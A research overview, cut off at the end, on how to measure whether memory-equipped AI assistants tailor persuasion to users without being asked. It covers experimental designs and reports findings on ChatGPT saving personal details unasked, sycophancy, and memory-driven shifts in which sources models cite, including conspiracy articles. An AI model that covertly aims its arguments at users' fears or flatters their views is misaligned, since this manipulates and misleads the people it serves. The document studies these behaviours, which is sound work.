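# Measuring whether language models use what they know about a user to tailor persuasion unasked

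## What counts as tailoring persuasion without being asked?

Large language models are the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Early assistants started every conversation with no record of previous ones, but the leading assistants now keep notes on things like a user's name, job, plans and worries. Developers call this feature memory and offer it as a convenience, because users don't have to repeat themselves and get answers that suit them better. The same notes could also help an assistant persuade users, since anyone who knows a person well has some idea which reasons will work on them. AI safety researchers have begun to ask whether language models choose their reasons this way without being told to, and how an outsider could tell.

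User history is whatever information an assistant has about a user from before the current question: past chats, stored memories, or a short written profile. Tailoring means choosing reasons, evidence, framing or tone because of who the user is. Tailoring is unrequested when it shapes persuasive content and neither the user nor the operator (the business or developer that deploys the model) asked for it.

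Suppose a doctor has prescribed Ruth and Daniel each a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and both ask the same assistant whether to take it. The assistant has stored from earlier chats that Ruth has two small children and that her father died of a heart attack at 51. It has also stored that Daniel is an engineer who likes figures and distrusts drug companies. It advises both to take the drug. Ruth's answer dwells on her father and on her children growing up with their mother. Daniel's answer gives the number of heart attacks that statins prevent per thousand patients, and mentions that the common statins are off patent, so no company earns much from his prescription.

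Neither answer contains a falsehood, and both give the same advice. Some of the difference is good practice, because a father's early heart attack raises Ruth's own risk and a competent doctor would mention it too. But her children don't affect whether the drug works, only how strongly the argument moves her. A defender of the assistant could reply that the children are among Ruth's own reasons for wanting to stay alive, and that a good friend would remind her of them. That reply is much of what makes the subject difficult. Ruth can't weigh it, because she sees only her own answer and never learns that Daniel got different reasons.

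### How a remembered fact reaches the answer

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. *A Diary It Rereads Every Time* (Bryson, 2026) compares its memory to a diary that it is handed at the start of each request. When the model seems to remember something, the surrounding software has stored the text and sent it again.

The process begins with extracting information about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced this step in the records of real ChatGPT users. ChatGPT has an internal tool named "bio" that adds, changes and deletes memory entries. When a user writes something that looks useful for later, the model sends the tool a short sentence about the user, and the tool returns a fixed phrase to confirm the update. Users can trigger this by telling ChatGPT to remember something, but according to OpenAI's documentation,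 the system can also save details without being asked.

The system next stores the entries in a list that belongs to the user's account, and the user can read, edit or delete them. When a new question arrives, retrieval software selects relevant text, which is old messages word for word in some systems and a paraphrased note in others. The software then adds this text to the model's input, beside the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the new question, and the model uses all of it to write its answer.

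Users see little of this. OpenAI (2025) notes in the October 2025 Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, that users may not know that system or developer messages exist. ChatGPT also cuts part of the text in very long conversations, and the user may not know which parts the model still has. Ruth can open her list of memories, but the answer does not show which of them were in the input when the model wrote it.

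The list also doesn't show everything a model can use. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory, a fact extracted from what the user wrote, from inference, a conclusion the user never stated. In their example, a woman asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She hasn't told the assistant her rank at work, how she gets on with her manager or what is wrong with her, but a model can plausibly guess all three. Similarly, an auditor wouldn't find a fear of dying young in Ruth's stored entries, but a model could infer it from two plain facts while composing the answer. Deleting the sensitive entries would not remove that possibility.

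### What ChatGPT had written down about its users

A study by Dash and colleagues gives evidence of how much persuasive material such lists hold. They recruited 80 people through the research platform Prolific, each with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants obtained their records using their right of access under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated them. The records contained 2,050 memory entries, all from 65 of the 80 people.

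Dash and colleagues report that ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without being asked. They searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found such requests behind only 84 entries. The search would miss requests worded differently, and it may have missed requests in other languages, since the terms they list are English and well over half of the participants lived in Europe. The true share is therefore probably somewhat lower, but the search would have to have missed a great many requests to overturn the finding that ChatGPT saved most of the entries without being asked.

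The most relevant finding for persuasion is that 52% of the entries contained psychological information. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the entries using seven categories of mental state from psychology. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model 93% of the time. Much of this information is harmless, since 73% of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. But Dash and colleagues also print entries about a person with a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions, and another who had felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. A third entry describes a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because money is short and doctors are hard to reach. That entry would be more useful than a list of favourite bands to anyone who wanted to influence the user, because it shows that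 the user has few chances to check the advice elsewhere.

Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy is to leave out sensitive details unless the user asks. The 35% figure is uncertain because GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched human labels only 74% of the time.

Most entries stayed close to what people had written. When GPT-4o checked them against each user's full history, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences, leaving 9% with weak or no support. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Such errors matter for measurement because an argument fitted to a mistaken picture of someone is still tailored, even if it doesn't suit them.

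The donated records show what ChatGPT stored. Dash and colleagues did not test how the entries affected later answers, so their study establishes that ordinary accounts contain information that could be used to tailor persuasion, but not whether ChatGPT uses it that way.

### Agreement, fit and influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in this research, is communication that tends to shift a person's beliefs, attitudes or choices, including plain advice with reasons. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, flattery or mirroring. Simple examples show that sycophancy and tailored persuasion can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them because both make an answer depend on who is asking.

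If a user's history shows no scientific training, the assistant might explain cholesterol in everyday words and leave out the names of the blood tests. This is the mildest kind of tailoring, and hardly anyone would object to it, because it makes the wording easier without changing the reasons.

Suppose a user's history shows that they believe garlic works as well as a statin, and the assistant tells them garlic should be fine. This is sycophancy, because the assistant shifts its advice to fit the user's false belief and doesn't try to change the user's mind.

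Finally, suppose the person with the fear of failure asks whether to accept a job offer. The assistant recommends accepting, as it would for anyone with the same prospects, and adds that people who let such chances go often come to see it as the great failure of their lives. The advice is unchanged, but the assistant has supported it with a reason that targets what this user is most easily hurt by.

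A useful check is to see which part of the answer changes when the user history changes. The model is agreeing with the user if its conclusion shifts towards their views, and fitting its argument to them if the conclusion stays the same but the support for it changes. Both can happen in one answer, as when an assistant tells Daniel that he is quite right to distrust drug companies and uses the goodwill to persuade him in favour of the drug.

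Tailoring an argument to someone is different from changing their mind. A model could fit an argument closely to Ruth and leave her unmoved, while a leaflet in the waiting room convinces her. Researchers use "propensity" for how often a model attempts a behaviour and "efficacy" for how far the behaviour changes what people believe or do. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, and much confusion comes from assuming that a persuasive model is one that attempts to persuade.

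### When tailoring becomes manipulation

Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it, but more precise definitions differ. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Whether Ruth's answer counts as manipulation depends on which element is applied.

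A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with causal influence diagrams, which map a system's decisions, the relevant features of its surroundings and its reward. The system has an incentive to control a feature when a path runs from its actions to its reward through that feature. If users who feel moved give better ratings, and training rewards good ratings, such a path runs through Ruth's feelings. Limited data or insufficient training can still keep a system from ever acting on an incentive.

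Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, and they say this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. One definition they review, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and could expect no better result from any of them, given its goals and its model of the world. But researchers can't simply read a language model's goals or world model out of it. Kenton and colleagues, whose work Carroll and colleagues also discuss, offer something closer to a test, which is to check whether a system changes its behaviour when the effects of that behaviour change. In Ruth's case, the test would be whether the system drops the appeal to her children once her record shows that emotional appeals put her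 off.

Many authors use covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of an attempt to influence them, to separate manipulation from persuasion. Ruth's case is awkward because she knows that she is reading advice with reasons but not that the assistant selected those reasons to suit her. Asking users what they noticed will not settle how covert an influence was, because people misunderstand how these systems work and being asked can make them more likely to say they noticed something.

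One definition of harm compares how a person fares after an action with how they would have fared without it. If the statin is right for Ruth, she fares better, so by this definition the assistant did not harm her. Philosophers who care about autonomy would disagree, because they consider it a harm to bypass someone's deliberation even when the outcome is good.

Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition of manipulation and no reliable tool for measuring it. That is a good practical reason to measure tailoring first, since doing so doesn't require judging intent or harm. A researcher can compare the answers a model gives with and without the user history, and argue afterwards about which differences should be called manipulation.

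### Who can ask for it

Whether tailoring counts as unrequested depends on who is entitled to request it. The October 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come second, followed by instructions from developers (called operators here) and then from users. Guidelines come last. They are defaults that even hints in the context can override, and OpenAI lists user history among the things that can do so. A remembered fact can therefore change a default without anyone giving an instruction.

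Some cases fall between a clear request for tailored persuasion and a clear ban on it, and researchers have to specify which one their experiment tests.

| What accompanies the question | Example | Status of tailored persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to persuade | "Talk me into this, you know what I'm like" | Requested |
| General instruction to personalise | "Adapt your answers to the user's profile" | Disputed |
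| Memory with no instruction | Stored facts about the user, and nothing else | Unrequested |
| Instruction not to tailor | "Give every user the same reasons" | Forbidden |

An explicit request can come from the user or the operator, and the difference matters morally. Ruth consents if she asks the assistant to talk her into taking the drug. But if a pharmacy chain's system prompt tells the assistant to win over hesitant customers with whatever it knows about them, the tailoring has been requested without Ruth's knowledge. This may well be worse than anything a model does unprompted, but it is a different problem because there is a person to hold responsible.

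A model could read an instruction to personalise as permission to appeal to a customer's fears, but most people who write one probably have only reading level, format and relevant facts in mind. A study that includes such an instruction should report those results separately from results where the model had memory but no such instruction.

The central case is a model that has memory of a user but no instructions to tailor persuasion, and even this case is not clear-cut. A user who turns memory on has arguably asked for some personalization. The model may also have instructions that the experimenter cannot see, since OpenAI notes that it may insert system messages that developers may not know about into a model's input. "No instruction" in an experiment therefore strictly means that the experimenter wrote none.

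If a model is instructed not to tailor its arguments and the reasons it gives still change with the user, it has clearly violated the instruction. This may be because it is disposed to tailor despite the instruction, or because it cannot disregard text in its input. Jurors have the same trouble when a judge tells them to ignore something they have just heard.

### What developers say their models may do

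OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition of the Spec on 29 October 2026, with a section on memory and other context. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes it, a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is stale, open to misreading or unsuitable for the audience. It should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and not treat a single request as a standing preference. Preferences gathered from context never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation, and if they ask how context shaped a reply, the model should give them a full and accurate account.

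Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the new edition, models should by default approach questions objectively. A user or developer may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This is a fairly direct rule against sycophancy. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage about steering people towards their own good, which warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may raise considerations that a user would regret having missed, such as the likely aftermath of an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

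OpenAI places what it calls red lines above all of this, and Mowshowitz reports that they are unchanged from the previous edition. In the 2025 text, OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It adds that personalisation in its own consumer products should never override any principle above the guideline level. The commitment on manipulation is worded for cases where people use a model against others. It fits less well when the model selects arguments on its own initiative.

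These rules only partly settle Ruth's case. Her father's heart attack is relevant, so the assistant may use it. The children look like context that the assistant used because it was available, though someone could defend mentioning them as a consideration Ruth would not want to overlook. If she asks why the answer brought them up, she should get a truthful reply, but she has to think of asking. Mowshowitz's summary of the new guidance is that a model should, where possible, work remembered information in silently or naturally. This reads better than a notice before every personal touch, but a model can follow the guidance and still leave users unaware that its reasons were chosen for them, which makes covertness hard to rule out.

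Anthropic, which develops Claude, has a constitution for its models. Mowshowitz writes that the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. An evaluator can turn a rule about unnecessary context into a checklist for scoring transcripts, but applying a standard of good character requires judging what a decent adviser would do knowing that a client is frightened.

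Either way, the documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the Spec is not evidence of how those models behave.

### What users accept

Users have their own views on what an assistant may infer about them. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from people's ChatGPT histories and showed them the results. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences, about twelve each. Each user chose half of theirs, and the other half were the ones the tool scored as most sensitive.

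Participants were generally comfortable, with an average rating of about 4 out of 5, and more curious than upset. Yet 14 of the 18 gave a low comfort rating to at least one inference. Much of the discomfort was linked to surprise. Inferences that people found intrusive but expected averaged 3.17 for comfort, against 1.74 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. These groups are small, at 12 and 23 inferences, but a statistical model of all the ratings also linked surprise and intrusiveness separately to discomfort. The result is hard to apply to hidden tailoring, because participants were reacting to inferences that the tool had shown them. Ruth never sees the guess about her fear, so it can't surprise her, and her calm as she reads the answer doesn't show that she would approve of how it was produced.

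Even accurate inferences were not always welcome. Participants rated 23 of the 166 inferences they judged accurate as of little use for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

Comfort also depended on who would use an inference, and what for. It averaged 3.75 when the AI platform would use it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act on the person's behalf. Participants explained the gap largely in terms of consent, saying they had chosen the platform and accepted a bargain with it, but not with the others. Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about an assistant that uses an inference to persuade someone to follow its advice, so the 3.75 doesn't show that participants would accept tailored persuasion. Such an assistant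 is still the platform they chose, but its use of the inference may look more like advertising.

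## How can an experiment show that user history changed an argument?

Reading the assistant's answer to Ruth isn't enough to tell whether her history shaped it. An assistant that knew nothing about her might also have urged her to think of the people who depend on her, as plenty of health leaflets do. To find out what the assistant would have written without her history, a researcher can run an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and compares the results.

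### Four histories for one question

The experimenter changes only the history and keeps the same model, question wording, system prompt and any documents the model can look up. The first comparison is between Ruth's history and no history. A difference between them could have several causes, which two more conditions help to separate.

| History supplied | Example | What the comparison reveals |
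|---|---|---|
| None | The statin question alone | The answer a stranger would get |
| Placebo memory | "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk" | Changes that come from having any memory at all |
| The user's own | Ruth's stored facts | The full effect of her history |
| Another user's | Daniel's stored facts | Changes that any personal history would cause |

Without a placebo, an experiment can mistake the effect of having any history for the effect of what the user revealed. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes an experiment in which users first had an unrelated chat, about organising a garage for example, and made a passing remark in it about anxiety or numbers. The assistant wrote its own notes on the chat and later answered a question about a decision. For Gemini, Google's model, the share of answers that left out important information rose 14 percentage points above the baseline.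 The same chat without the remark raised the share from 16% to 27%, so the remark itself added about 3 points, which could have been chance. A placebo should therefore be irrelevant but resemble the real history in form, so one sentence about a houseplant is a poor match for a long chat log.

Swapping in another user's history can also mislead, because it changes the topic along with the person. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system trained to sort news articles into categories with the help of six earlier articles from the same user's profile. Accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the researchers replaced those six with a random user's articles, which were mostly about other subjects. It fell by 3.6 points when they used the most similar available user instead, and by 0.9 points when they combined other people's articles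 to match the original history in category and content. Most of the first drop therefore seems to come from the change in topic rather than the loss of information about the individual. Persuasion is a very different task from sorting news, so the sizes of these drops won't carry over, but experiments on persuasion will face the same problem.

If the experimenter replaces Ruth's history with that of someone who has only ever asked about football, the assistant's answers will differ for reasons that have little to do with tailored persuasion. A better replacement is the history of another patient with the same prescription, a similar age and a parent who also died young of a heart attack, but with no children and a different temperament. Both histories then give the assistant the same medical grounds for its advice, so the experimenter won't mistake good medical practice for tailoring.

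Each condition needs many runs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce an argument about family in one run and about statistics in the next. One answer per user therefore can't show that history changed the argument. Researchers can measure the random variation by repeating an identical input, and any effect of history has to exceed it.

### Sensitivity

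Write P(h) for the distribution of answers that a model gives to a fixed question when it has history h. Sensitivity is the distance between two such distributions:

S(h, h′) = d(P(h), P(h′))

Here d is a measure of distance that the researcher chooses in advance. A simple method is to sort the answers by their main reason, find how much each category's share differs between the two sets, add up the absolute differences and halve the total. Suppose that with no history the assistant leads with statistics in 70 of 100 answers, with family in 10 and with side effects in 20. With Ruth's history, the counts are 40, 45 and 15. The differences are 30, 35 and 5, which add up to 70, so the sensitivity is 35 percentage points. This means that 35 of the 100 answers in one set would have to change category for its counts to match the other's.

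This distance can't be negative, so chance alone will nearly always put it above zero. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels that record which history produced which answer, recalculating the distance, and repeating this thousands of times. If the real distance is no larger than the distances from the shuffled data, the history made no detectable difference.

The choice of categories matters more than the formula. To detect tailored arguments, an experiment has to sort answers by the reasons, evidence or emotional appeals they use. Sorting the same answers by reading level would only show whether the assistant simplifies its wording for some users.

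### TRACE: one remembered sentence and the sources an agent cites

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) measured sensitivity in this sense for six recent models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Hagar built TRACE, open-source software that runs a model as an agent (a model that can use tools such as web search) and lets a researcher change one part of the agent's set-up at a time.

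The agents answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, including which party would win the Senate and whether fraud was likely to play a role. Hagar fixed the search results in advance, so every agent saw the same ten articles for a given question: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only the memory changed between conditions. It was a sentence or two in a hidden message just before the question, with no instruction about how to use it. Ten memory conditions, six models, five questions and ten repetitions made 3,000 trials. Each answer with a memory had a matching answer without one, from the same model and with the articles in the same order.

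Hagar scored the partisan balance of the first three sources in each answer, or of all its sources if it had fewer than three. The score is the number of right-leaning sources minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the total number of those first sources. It runs from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right).

| Memory | Effect on citations, averaged over six models |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline; every model leaned left, from −0.10 to −0.36 |
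| User is a Republican | Balance moved right by 0.125 |
| User is a Democrat | Balance moved left by 0.035, not clearly different from zero |
| User is a college professor | Balance moved left by 0.04, not significant |
| User is a real estate broker | Balance moved left by 0.03, not significant |
| User likes a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher in the first three sources 33 points more often |
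| User likes a named centrist publisher | 33 points more often |
| User likes a named right-leaning publisher | 39 points more often |
| User distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | Balance moved right by 0.123; conspiracy article cited 6.3 points more often |
| User keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

The publisher memories had by far the largest effect. GPT-6 Luna placed the named right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 8% of answers without the memory and 58% with it. The Claude models cite about seven of the ten articles with or without the memory, so it mostly moved the favoured publisher up their list. This sensitivity is fairly innocent, since a user who likes a newspaper may well be glad to see it cited.

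The Republican memory is more relevant to unrequested tailoring because it contains no preference about sources. Its effect amounts to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one of every five answers. The Democrat memory had a smaller effect, possibly because the citations already leaned left. When Hagar compared the Democrat memory with the houseplant memory instead of with no memory, the leftward shift was 0.05 and distinguishable from zero.

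The occupation memories tested whether agents would guess a user's politics from their job and act on the guess. In the US, professors are among the most Democratic occupations and estate brokers among the most Republican. An agent that acted on such a guess should have moved the two groups apart, but both moved slightly left. The agents responded to information stated in the memory but showed no sign of acting on a party guessed from the user's job.

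The conspiracy result is less certain than it looks in the table. The OpenAI models never cited those articles. Among the Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 went from citing them in 24% of answers to 54%, while the changes for the other two were not statistically significant and went in opposite directions. The increase became uncertain when Hagar used a different statistical model. It also became uncertain when Hagar left either of two questions out of the set of five. A citation counted even if the answer criticised the article. The memory combined distrust of the media with a theory about the election, so the experiment cannot show which of the two had the effect.

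Averaged over all models, the placebo had no effect, but Claude Opus 5.5's answers moved right by 0.133 when it was told about the houseplant, more than when it was told the user was a Republican (0.073). With five outcomes and six models, chance alone should produce one or two results like that. Figures for a single model, which rest on 50 pairs of answers, are therefore unreliable unless they are very large.

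TRACE is good evidence that a remembered sentence can change the evidence a model presents when nobody has told the model to personalise. But Hagar did not score the answers' conclusions, so the Republican user may have received a different Senate forecast or the same forecast with different support. Hagar also didn't test whether the answers changed readers' minds. The memories were far shorter than those in a real account, and TRACE doesn't reproduce any commercial assistant.

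### Fit

An answer can change with the user's history without suiting the user any better. Fit is how much more a person is persuaded by an answer written for them than by one written for someone else. Measuring fit requires people to read answers written for each other.

Suppose users A and B ask the same question, and the assistant writes one answer using A's history and another using B's. Both answers argue for the same conclusion. Each user rates their agreement with that conclusion from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The numbers below are invented.

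| | After reading A's answer | After reading B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| User A moves | 8 points | 5 points |
| User B moves | 5 points | 6 points |

A's own answer beats the swapped one by 3 points, and B's own answer beats the swapped one by 1. Fit is the average of the two:

F = ((8 − 5) + (6 − 5)) / 2 = 2 points

Without the swap, the experimenter would know only that A moved 8 points and B moved 6. That could mean that the tailoring worked, that both answers were good for anybody, or that A and B are easy to persuade. The swap lets the experimenter separate these explanations. Suppose a reader's movement is the sum of how persuadable the reader is, how good the answer is for anybody, and a bonus f if the answer was written for that reader. Subtracting A's movement on B's answer from A's movement on A's own answer cancels A's persuadability and leaves (quality of A's answer − quality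 of B's answer) + f. The same subtraction for B leaves the quality difference with its sign reversed, plus f. The average of the two results is f. In the example, A's answer is 1 point better for everyone, and the match adds 2 points. The calculation is only approximate if the parts don't simply add up, for instance because A is already close to 100 and has no room to move.

Reading one answer affects how a person responds to a second on the same question, so experimenters have to randomly assign many people to an answer based on their own history or one based on someone else's, and compare the averages. They should also measure everyone's opinions first, because the groups can differ from the start. In a five-day Google DeepMind trial, the memory group already differed from the others before the model had any memories of its users.

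Positive fit can still be misleading, because an answer written for somebody else may put the reader off. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short appeals for cancer charities. Some appeals suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were written for someone with the opposite traits. In the second of their two experiments, 642 participants rated the persuasiveness of appeals written by GPT-4.5 on a seven-point scale. The matched appeals scored 4.93, the generic ones 4.94 and the mismatched ones 4.55. Fit was therefore about 0.4 points, but tailoring gained nothing over a generic appeal, and all of the fit came from the mismatched appeals scoring lower.

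Donations in the same experiment followed a different pattern. Participants gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus money in response to matched appeals, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for mismatched ones. These averages include appeals by human writers. Matching increased donations here, although the first experiment had found no such advantage over generic appeals. Caffier and colleagues also told the model to tailor its appeals, so their results show the effect of tailoring but not whether a model attempts it unasked.

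An experiment on fit therefore also needs the answer the assistant writes with no user history. If user A in the invented example moved 8 points after reading that answer and user B moved 6, fit would still be 2 points. But knowing about the users would not have made the assistant more persuasive to either of them.

### Keeping the conclusion the same

Fit means little if the two answers argue for different conclusions. Suppose the assistant tells the user who believes in garlic that garlic is fine, and tells a user who trusts the doctor to take the statin. Each user will probably find their own answer more convincing than the other's. The swap would then show a large fit, even though the assistant had only agreed with each user. Measuring movement in points wouldn't help either, because the two answers push towards opposite ends of the scale.

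The researcher can use only questions on which the model gives everyone the same recommendation, as it did with Ruth and Daniel. This is the most natural remedy, but it limits the range of topics. The researcher can instead discard pairs of answers that reach different conclusions. This removes the cases where history mattered most, so the researcher should at least report how many pairs were discarded.

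The experimenter can also assign the conclusion that the model argues for. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an investment task in which an AI discussed three companies with 240 participants. The researchers rotated the assigned ranking of the companies through all six possible orders, so it did not depend on who the participant was. The evidence about the companies stayed the same, while the style of the conversation and the framing of stock arguments varied. Any tailoring can still be unrequested in this design, provided the instruction doesn't mention the user. But because the model is told to argue for a position, the experiment can't show whether it would have tried to persuade anyone without being asked.

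### Information and instruction

Much of the existing research can't show whether models tailor persuasion unasked, because the experimenters told them to do it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) observes that most studies of personalised persuasion instruct the model to tailor its responses to the user's opinions or background. In the comparison group, the model usually gets neither the information about the user nor the instruction, so any difference between the groups could come from either.

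*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test that separately varied whether a chatbot received readings from body sensors and whether it was instructed to use them. The chatbot, based on GPT-4 Turbo, responded to people whose heart rate was raised. Four researchers who didn't know which condition each response came from judged whether it adapted to the person's emotion. They saw adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the readings and the instruction, and in 15.1% when it had the instruction alone. With the readings alone the figure was 2.8%, compared with 7.1% with neither, so in this test the readings did not increase adaptation by themselves.

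That result does not support a conclusion about memory in general. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a list of heart-rate variations is hard to interpret without an explanation of its purpose. Hagar's agents received plain sentences with no instruction and did change their citations.

In their main trial, Wei and colleagues removed the sensor readings and the instruction together. Twenty-four people argued with the chatbot through a virtual-reality headset, and before they knew about the sensors they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when sensing was on. The instruction also told the model to choose a tone, and the chatbot asked fewer questions with sensing on. The higher ratings could therefore come from a more assertive style that had little to do with users' pulse readings. Crossing the two factors in the main experiment as well, by giving the model each user's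 history with and without an instruction to personalise, would solve this problem.

### Longer inputs and invented people

Adding a history also makes the input longer, which can itself change how a model behaves. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in a sycophancy experiment similar to the four-history design. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages containing claims by fictional users, and counted how often the models agreed when they should have objected. A one-paragraph profile of the right user raised that rate by 7.0 percentage points, and a profile of a different user raised it by 0.3. A conversation of about 24,000 words on unrelated maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5, so length alone can't explain the increase, at least at the one length they tested.

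The gap between the right profile and the wrong one is imperfect evidence that models respond to the particular person, because it has the weakness that Romanova and colleagues identified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to draw agreement from one fictional user and took the wrong profile from the most dissimilar person they could find, so the right profile was also more likely to bear on the subject of the message. A wrong profile from someone with similar interests but different opinions would have made a harder test. The result was different for whole conversations. Another person's chat raised inappropriate agreement by 2.2 points and the user's own raised it by 1.7, so the increase had little to do with whose chat it was.

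Those users were synthetic, as are many in this field. Invented profiles are inexpensive, and they let an experimenter change one trait at a time without exposing anyone's private information. But an invented profile might state clearly that the user fears failure, whereas a real account mixes the evidence with recipes, spreadsheet formulas and occasional false entries. A model may readily tailor its arguments to a trait in an invented profile but overlook the same trait in a real account.

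### Can a model stand in for the reader?

Testing fit on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often test it on language models instead. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out that automated tests of persuasion differ widely. Some have a model write a single text, some have it talk to a simulated listener or take part in a debate, and some record only whether it tries to persuade. These tests can measure sensitivity or propensity well enough, but they can measure fit only if models respond to arguments as people do.

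Simulated users don't always push back when real users would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user said, and compared the user's next message with one written by a simulator. Real users who replied pushed back in 20.5% of cases after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back in 27.1% of cases after either. Its pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of correct positions and 49% of incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. That simulator would be a bad subject for testing Ruth's answer, which contains nothing false. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to real users, so simulators may still be useful, but researchers have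 to check each one before relying on it.

LLM judges have a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They asked eight models to take the role of the original poster and judge each reply in 3,016 pairs. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. The models' agreement with the posters' own verdicts ranged from 0.079 to 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

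Replies that relied purely on emotion had changed the poster's mind in 42% of cases, but the models on average accepted only 24% of them. This comparison rests on few examples, because only about 60 replies, or 1%, were purely emotional. If the pattern holds, an LLM judge would underrate the kind of appeal that the assistant made to Ruth, and might rank Daniel's statistics above it when real readers would not. An experiment that used such a judge could report no fit for emotional tailoring even when it works on people.

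The wording of the judge's task also changes the verdicts. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to convince. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's wrong predictions of a change of mind fell from 37.6% of all cases to 8.6%, but its share of missed changes rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. An experimenter could make the same answers look persuasive or unpersuasive by rewording the prompt.

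LLM judges are easier to trust when they label what an answer contains, such as whether it mentions the user's children, because two people can check a sample by hand. The judge still shouldn't see which history produced the answer. A judge that has read about Ruth's children may label a sentence as an appeal to them when it would otherwise have labeled it as ordinary advice.

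## Do assistants persuade when nobody has asked them to?

An assistant can tailor persuasion unasked only if it persuades unasked. If it gave Ruth the facts about statins and left the decision to her, it would have no argument to tailor to her children or her father. Several research groups have tried to count how often models argue for something without being told to persuade. They give the models no user history, so their counts are a baseline for experiments that include it.

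### An audit of everyday conversations

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) started with 40 posts from four Reddit forums on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of complicated things. They turned each post into a one-sentence question, such as why so many more people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years.

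They then simulated both sides of a conversation. The simulated user replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts, and one of five models played the assistant: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 or DeepSeek V3. The assistant had one of two prompts, only one of which told it to be persuasive. The combinations (40 × 15 × 5 × 2) make 6,000 conversations, half of them without any request to persuade.

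An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies that models wrote without the instruction. The most common were logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, and framing (presenting a matter in a particular light), in 34.3%. For comparison, Poungpeth and colleagues collected 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same posts. Of those, 63.4% contained at least one technique and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. The human commenters appealed to negative emotions and cited the experience of non-experts more often than the models did.

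### When an explanation counts as persuasion

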